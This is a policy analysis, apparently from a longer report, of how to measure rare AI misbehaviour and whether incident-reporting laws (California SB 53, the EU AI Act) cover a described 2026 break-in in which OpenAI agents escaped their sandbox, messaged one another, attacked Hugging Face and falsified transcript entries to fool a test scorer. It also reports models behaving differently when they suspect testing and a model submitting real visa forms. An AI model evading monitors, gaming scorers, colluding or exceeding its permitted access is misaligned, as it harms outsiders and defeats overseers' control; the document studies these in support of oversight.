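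Suspicion of being tested is much more damaging to a finding of no misbehaviour. Suppose a model attacks nobody in 300 runs but suspects a test in 270 of them. If suspicion is enough to make it behave, only 30 runs are informative, and the upper bound on its attack rate is 10% instead of 1%. Other AISI studies face this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. In a later test of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again saw no spontaneous sabotage, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. Mythos Preview did continue sabotage that was already under way, at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

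### Three ways to estimate rare behaviour

A few hundred runs are enough to detect behaviour as common as Mythos 5's attacks. A legal limit on catastrophic behaviour would have to be set at a far lower rate, perhaps 1 in 10,000 or less. Testers have three main ways to estimate rates that low.

**Running many trials** is the simplest method. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs in which it never occurs. Each run in Anthropic's September study took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours per run, one copy of a model would need about 34 years to complete 30,000 runs, although a developer could run thousands of copies at once.

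Requiring zero events would also fail many good models. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 runs is ten times safer than the limit requires, but it has only a 74% chance (*e*^−0.3) of completing 30,000 runs without an event. A rule could allow up to three events if it required about 77,500 runs. The safer model would then pass 99% of the time, while a model at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time.

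The assumption that most often fails is that the trials are independent. If testers run each scenario *m* times, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of runs and *ρ* measures how strongly repetitions of a scenario resemble each other. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs came from 100 scenarios, each run three times. If the repetitions were unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the bound on its attack rate would be 1%. If every repetition gave the same result (*ρ* = 1), there would really be only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3%. Thirty thousand repetitions of 100 scenarios would say very little about the hundred-and-first.

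**Extrapolating from the tail** needs fewer trials. Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts the first section described, ranked test queries by *p*, the probability of a harmful answer, and examined those with the highest values. In many datasets, −ln(−ln *p*) rises in a nearly straight line as queries become exponentially rarer, so testers can extend the line to estimate *p* for queries too rare to appear in the test.

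For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the line stays straight, −ln *p* falls by another third for each further factor of ten:

| Worst query in | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
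| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The last two rows are forecasts. They fail if the trend stops being linear, or if real queries include a kind missing from the sample. Ordinary hacking exercises would probably have given no hint of what Mythos 5 would do when the only intended solution was off limits. The method is also harder to use with agents. A researcher can calculate the probability of a particular short answer with fairly little compute, but a long attack can unfold in very many ways, so estimating its probability may take many full runs.

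**Replaying real usage**, as OpenAI's researchers did in their ChatGPT simulation, removes the need to invent situations. Usage records contain ordinary requests in roughly their true proportions, and real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

This method fails when future use differs from past use. People give a more capable model harder jobs and connect it to new tools, so past records may leave out the situations that matter most. Replays of agents' work also stop matching the record once the new model does something the old one didn't. The record no longer shows how the outside world would have responded, so the tester has to simulate the rest. A long replay gradually becomes an ordinary simulation, with the same risk that the model will notice it is in one.

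### Does the rate belong to the model?

The best argument against a propensity trigger is that the tests give inconsistent results. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's September replicas but delivered malicious code in at most 1% of AISI's 100 scenarios. The tests used different exercises and counted different actions, which may explain the gap. Even so, both models would have exceeded a legal limit of 10% in Anthropic's test but not in AISI's.

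Different tests can even rank the same models differently. In OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but in AISI's scenarios Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. The reversal may be partly due to Astra treating the tools as fake.

The underlying difficulty is that an overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = Σ (share of situation *s*) × (rate in situation *s*)

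A developer has some control over how often a model attacks in each kind of situation. Customers largely control how often each situation arises, through the tasks they set, the instructions they write and the tools they connect. If a rare kind of situation makes up 1 task in 10,000, and a model attacks in 80% of such tasks but nowhere else, its overall rate is 0.008%. For a customer whose business consists entirely of such tasks, the rate is 80%. Later fine-tuning can change both figures. Among the limitations of its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that propensities will change suddenly as models grow.

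Supporters of a propensity rule can reply that a law does not need the true overall rate, because it can specify the situations in which models are tested. Regulators measure a car's emissions on a standard driving cycle, even though nobody drives exactly that cycle, because a standard makes cars comparable and gives manufacturers a definite target. Similarly, a law could define a dangerous tendency as attacking outsiders in at least a certain share of a fixed set of exercises.

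Car emissions testing also shows how this can go wrong. In 2015 US regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The European Union responded by adding tests on public roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to check laboratory results against records of real use.

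Using a fixed set of situations therefore makes the measurement repeatable, but does not ensure that it predicts behaviour elsewhere. This may be acceptable for a trigger. If a model attacks simulated strangers in 60% of plausible exercises, a regulator has good reason to require stronger controls, even without knowing the rate in ordinary use. A low score on the same exercises is much weaker evidence for discharging an obligation.

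### What a propensity rule would have to specify

A rule of this kind would need considerably more detail than a compute threshold:

- **What counts as the behaviour.** AISI's replay counted preparing an attack, while the table above counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. The rule should also record why a model held back, so that a lack of skill does not pass for restraint. (California's law already makes one kind of deception by a model reportable, but only outside tests designed to elicit it.)
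- **The situations.** These include the instructions, the tools, the safeguards in operation and the point at which the test starts. An independent body could draw them from a large unpublished pool and replace them regularly. It should include exercises with no permitted solution, since these caused trouble in several of the 2026 incidents.
- **The number of different scenarios,** as well as the number of runs, and how many failures the rule allows.
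- **How to treat suspicion.** Misconduct could count whether or not the model suspected a test. A clean run could count only if there was no sign of suspicion, either in the model's reasoning or when testers questioned it afterwards.
- **When to test again.** New training should require a new test, and so should a major change in the tools or access that the developer provides. A customer who fine-tunes the model or gives it much wider access could owe a smaller test of its own.

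Suppose the rule required stronger monitoring of any model that attacked outsiders in more than 10% of such scenarios. On AISI's results, Mythos 5 and Astra would clearly meet the trigger, and the five models at 7% or less would probably not. Opus 4.8 would be in dispute because it attacked in 8% of 200 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%, even before allowing for repeated scenarios and unfinished runs. A 1% limit would lead to more disputes, because Opus 5 scored about 1% and Mythos 5.1's single attack in 300 runs would give an upper bound of 1.6%. Mythos 5.1's developer would then have to pay for more scenarios or accept the monitoring.

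The independent body could add new scenarios after each reported incident. Anthropic did this for its own tests when it added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Developers would read the same incident reports and train their models on similar cases, which is desirable if what the models learn carries over to other situations. To test whether it does, the body would have to keep some scenarios secret from developers and make them substantially different from any published incident.

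## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

California's incident-reporting law already contains a small rule based on propensity. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

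### What counts as a critical safety incident

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

1. **Tampering with weights.** Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
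3. **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

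A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm to have occurred. A single event is enough, and it matters because of what it suggests the model may do later. The clause is therefore a propensity trigger, though a crude one, because it doesn't specify a rate or a range of situations. The exception for tests protects developers that look for deception, who would otherwise have to report to the state whenever a test elicited it.

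Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written 18 days before the governor signed the bill, lists changes lawmakers had made to satisfy opponents. One limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and the models supposedly cut off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

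OpenAI's technical report says the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' motive matters for the legal question. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but they expected the test's scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

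### Did the break-in meet the definition?

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

This is clearly right for the three kinds that require harm. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out the clauses on weights and loss of control. The loss-of-control clause would have fitted the event very well without the words "causing death or bodily injury". The break-in was also the kind of conduct the catastrophic harm clause covers, a cyberattack with no human supervision, but nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near $1 billion.

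It is less clear whether the deception clause applies, but the exception for tests probably doesn't decide the question. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

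There is also good evidence that agents used deceptive techniques. They devised a way to appear to run one command while running another, and Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of the transcripts examined, or over 7%, contained false entries made this way. Agents also tried to alter records of their earlier actions. The false entries the investigators saw were small experiments, easy for a reader to notice, and the investigators did not see agents successfully change the master copies of the transcripts.

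It is harder to show that the agents used these techniques *against the developer*. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool an automated test scorer, which OpenAI could argue is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. A prosecutor could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, that OpenAI's staff use the same transcripts to see what agents have done, and that a false transcript misleads whoever reads it. The statute does not say that the deception must be aimed at a person, but it does refer to a model using deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring. This wording suggests that purpose matters, and the agents' purpose was mostly to pass a test.

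The last requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum size for the increase and no baseline for measuring it. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered is fairly strong evidence of increased risk, and OpenAI took the event seriously enough to stop some of its training for two weeks. On a strict reading, though, the deception itself has to demonstrate the risk, and a few clumsy false entries meant for a scorer are much weaker evidence than the attack.

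The deception clause could therefore have applied, but the state's conclusion is defensible. Its timing is harder to defend, because Snow spoke on 10 August and the investigators did not publish their evidence about falsified records until 26 August. The background paper for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted the deception clause.

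All four kinds also require a frontier model. If the research prototype fell below the compute threshold, the law would not have required OpenAI to report anything the prototype did. This may be what McCandlish meant by saying that the threshold left the break-in outside regulation.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Prompted by an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

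Other cases emerged in other ways, mostly late.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it or made it public | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters | September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (the culprit) |
| Claude models break into three organisations during hacking tests | Before the end of July | Anthropic, searching its old records | 30 July |
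| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October |
| A Claude model files 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | October |

Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's admission showed there might be something to find. The visa applications and the police tip come from Anthropic's October report on unintended actions, which Hoefer (2026) discusses in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications.

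None of these discoveries came from a mandatory report under SB 53. Even if OpenAI had filed one in July, the public might not have learned of it, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to which companies have problems. In July, KQED could name only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already found 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in a study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That count included faked results as well as escapes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But METR had non-public information from all four companies, and it found far more than their announcements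 revealed. A regulator that ranked companies by voluntary disclosures would rate those that searched hardest as the worst.

SB 53 has a similar flaw, because the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company with weak monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so owes fewer reports. The law requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but sets no minimum standard.

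Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If companies and officials keep interpreting the law as they did in July, the first summary could list no incidents for 2026.

### Earlier warnings and reporting deadlines

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company's staff had several chances to notice the problem before July. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report each discovery if it had counted as an incident.

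| Discovery (2026) | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: an internal team sees agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June: security staff trace suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test, and advise that the test need not stop | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find that an internal software service has been taken over, and shut it down | 20 July | 8 July |
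| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems four days later. Only the May report would have been due before then under a 15-day rule, but the first three reports would have been due under a 72-hour rule.

A duty to report to the state could have helped by forcing staff to raise the agents' messages with somebody senior, who would have had to decide whether to send a report. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. A report would not in itself have stopped the tests.

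However, none of these early events met SB 53's definition, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing unless the definition had also been broader.

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a broader definition in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, even if nobody had been hurt. Those ways included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

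SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the law would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had requested and the controls around them failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but it could not have argued that the agents were deceiving only a scorer.

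The bill went well beyond reporting. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

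Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But three of the four kinds of incident in the law he signed a year later count only once harm has occurred. A state that wants evidence before it regulates has good reason to collect reports of events that stop short of catastrophe, because they are the main evidence it can get before one happens.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined such incidents much as SB 1047 did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, and it now uses California's term, "critical safety incident". If the two states define the term the same way, an event like the July break-in would fall outside New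 York's rule too. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

### Should near misses be reportable?

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Office of Emergency Services has in effect taken the opposite view, with its spokesperson telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

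The office has a point, because AI companies, like all large companies, face constant attempts to break into their systems, and an emergency agency has little use for a report on each one. But in July the AI company's own models carried out the attack, and a rule can quite easily distinguish attacks by a company's models from attacks on the company.

Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, did so a month later in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had imposed, whether or not anybody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created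 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat that as an instructed action, so ordinary misuse falls outside the definition.

Under this definition, the break-in was clearly a control incident, and so were the events at OpenAI in late May and early July. The earliest event in OpenAI's account, an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, would probably count as a near miss. The visa applications also look like a control incident, as Hoefer notes, although they did no obvious damage.

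Whether the break-in was a "near miss" depends on which harm is meant. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, uses the term for events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The break-in does not fit that definition because it harmed Hugging Face, though it was at most a near miss relative to SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A law that required "near misses" to be reported without specifying the harm would lead to the same dispute.

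The strongest objection to GovAI's proposal is that it would probably produce too many reports. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a developer whose agents did a million such tasks a day would have to report more than 600 events each day. Officials could not read them all and could easily miss the important ones.

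A rule could deal with this by requiring individual reports only for the most serious events. These might include any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems, takeover of a developer's internal systems, or successful tampering with the records used for monitoring. Developers would report everything else as totals every few months. Each discovery from 5 July onwards would then have required its own report. The late May discovery might have appeared only in a total, unless the rule also required individual reports of unauthorised internet access.

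The totals would mean little without the number of tasks and the share that the developer monitored. Suppose two companies each run a million tasks. The first monitors all of them and finds 30 incidents. The second monitors a random 5% and finds 3, so it probably has about 60 in total, twice as many as the first.

SB 53 already fills part of the gap that GovAI's recommendation on internal use addresses. The law does not limit critical safety incidents to released models, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July break-in involved internal use, but that is not why it fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

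Two of GovAI's less prominent recommendations deal with detection. The first is to specify what data developers must preserve, since Anthropic could search its old test runs only because it had kept the records. The second is to make it easier to identify whose agent took an action. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the attack to OpenAI, it could have told the company days before OpenAI worked it out.

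### Safe harbours and outside investigators

A company that reports candidly takes a legal risk. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, can see them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

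GovAI therefore recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* earlier suggested protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

American pilots, for example, have long been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not penalize it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

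Anonymity would be difficult to copy for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity. The limits on the protection would be easier to copy. A safe harbour could stop regulators from basing a fine on a prompt report, while still letting victims sue and giving no protection to companies that report late or conceal what happened. If it also excused the underlying conduct, a company could run a careless test, report the result and owe nothing.

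The Hugging Face case also shows the limits of voluntary investigations. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. They agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They write that concern about a harsh report discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They were unusually open about this pressure, which any investigator who depends on an invitation will face.

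GovAI would make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would remove the need for an invitation and let the investigators examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. It would also answer a question that remains open after the voluntary investigation, which is why the warnings of May and June did not lead OpenAI to stop the tests. (OpenAI says that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It also notified authorities in the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.)

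### New federal demands

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists other rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public. One bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

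In October the White House demanded more of AI companies without changing the law. Its new Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, responded to the visa applications by telling the companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It gave a defence official, Emil Michael, the job of building a reporting system, and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

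Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report incidents. If that is accurate, the federal government is moving towards a temporary safe harbour before it has made reporting compulsory. Companies would gain some protection for reporting, but could still decide which events were worth reporting.

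The demand for reports of "rogue behaviour" and the three agencies' definition of a control incident would both cover the July break-in, but neither is legally binding. SB 53 is binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it defines incidents much more narrowly.

After the break-in, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of its incident rule, because the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that of "critical safety incident". Nobody therefore has a standing duty to review the definition that kept the break-in from being reportable.

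SB 53 contains another route to a broader rule. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks California law if it opts in and fails to comply. If the federal agencies turn their October guidance into a sufficiently strict reporting standard, California could make it binding on any developer that opts in. A company might opt in to avoid preparing separate reports for California and the federal government. Developers that wanted to report as little as possible would stay with the narrower state definition.

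## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines all three kinds of trigger. Capability mostly decides which models fall under its strictest rules, which cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Developers of these models must assess both what the models can do and what they tend to do, and must report serious incidents. OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

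### How a model comes under the strictest rules

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the EU's.

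The definition and the presumption can cover different models. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, so a model that led the field in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2027, even though it could do just as much harm. The threshold for the presumption stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, so the presumption covers more models each year as computing power gets cheaper. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but a large increase could remove the presumption from older models that are still as useful to criminals as before.

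The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the capability condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the deadline can fall well before training ends.

With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company could therefore make the argument for a disappointing model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, but not for a very capable model that has never misbehaved in a test, because the trigger is capability rather than behaviour. The burden of proof is on the company, much as it was when Anthropic could not rule out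 that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, but under the Act the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of registered end-users and the model's reach. The law presumes that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

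A model's reach is separate from its capabilities, propensities and observed incidents. It corresponds to the number of tasks in the first section's example, where changing that number changed the number of intrusions even though the model stayed the same. Counting users is therefore sensible, but it is less clear that the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, but Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, from the law's explanatory preamble, treats reach as an alternative to those capabilities. A preamble cannot override the articles, so the developer of a widely used model without high-impact capabilities would have grounds to object.

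### What the code asks companies to assess

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but leaves the method open. Independent experts drew up a voluntary code in 2025, and its safety and security chapter gives the details (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so in some other way.

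Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they consider the model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", meaning the features of its surroundings that affect what it can do, such as the tools it can use and how closely people oversee it. Affordances are close to what the first section called opportunity.

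The code describes propensities as a model's "inclinations or tendencies" to behave in certain ways, and names ten:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values
- a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully
- a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure its sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests
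- "goal-pursuing", power-seeking, or harmful resistance to having its goals changed
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

The list was written before the Hugging Face break-in but covers it rather well. The agents cooperated without permission to attack another company, so both lawlessness and collusion apply. However, the code does not set standard situations for measuring such behavior, or a rate above which a model counts as lawless. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in the UK AI Security Institute's tests fell sharply when the instructions were more explicit, so a company could not tell from the code which rate to use.

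Under the code's standard for testing, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation for propensities as well as capabilities, and must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. That is the right aim, but the experiments on test awareness show that nobody yet knows how to achieve it reliably.

### When a risk is unacceptable

Each signatory writes a framework that divides the four risks into tiers and states which tiers it considers acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though a company may add propensities to the definition. Capability therefore brings a model under the rules and then does much to determine its risk tiers, while propensity is considered mainly in the analysis of how likely harm is.

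A full assessment has four steps, and a company must complete one at least before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, using tests, other evidence and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

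The company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risks are acceptable. It may have to hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale.

On paper, this commitment is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which since February 2026 has no longer included a promise to stop if the company cannot make a model safe alone. Anthropic has nevertheless signed the code. How much the commitment adds depends on the acceptance criteria, which each company writes, but the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can challenge it.

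Signatories must also review their frameworks every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate. The code's examples include serious incidents or near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk, and a material change in a model's capabilities or propensities. A change in propensity alone can therefore trigger an obligation, though only to review the framework. Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer would plausibly have been grounds for an early review, even though it revealed little new about the model's skill.

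### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. The code turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

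| Harm | In the Act's definition? | First report due under the code | Did the break-in cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | No sign of it |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | Not by name | 5 days | Yes |
| Death | Yes | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | Arguable |

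After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies must also keep the relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident.

Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. They can be included in a report about a serious incident, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but these rules do not require a company that has had only near misses to report them.

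Companies have had little official guidance on what "serious" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the definition for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes uses such as recruitment, but does not cover systemic-risk models. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

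### Was the break-in a serious incident?

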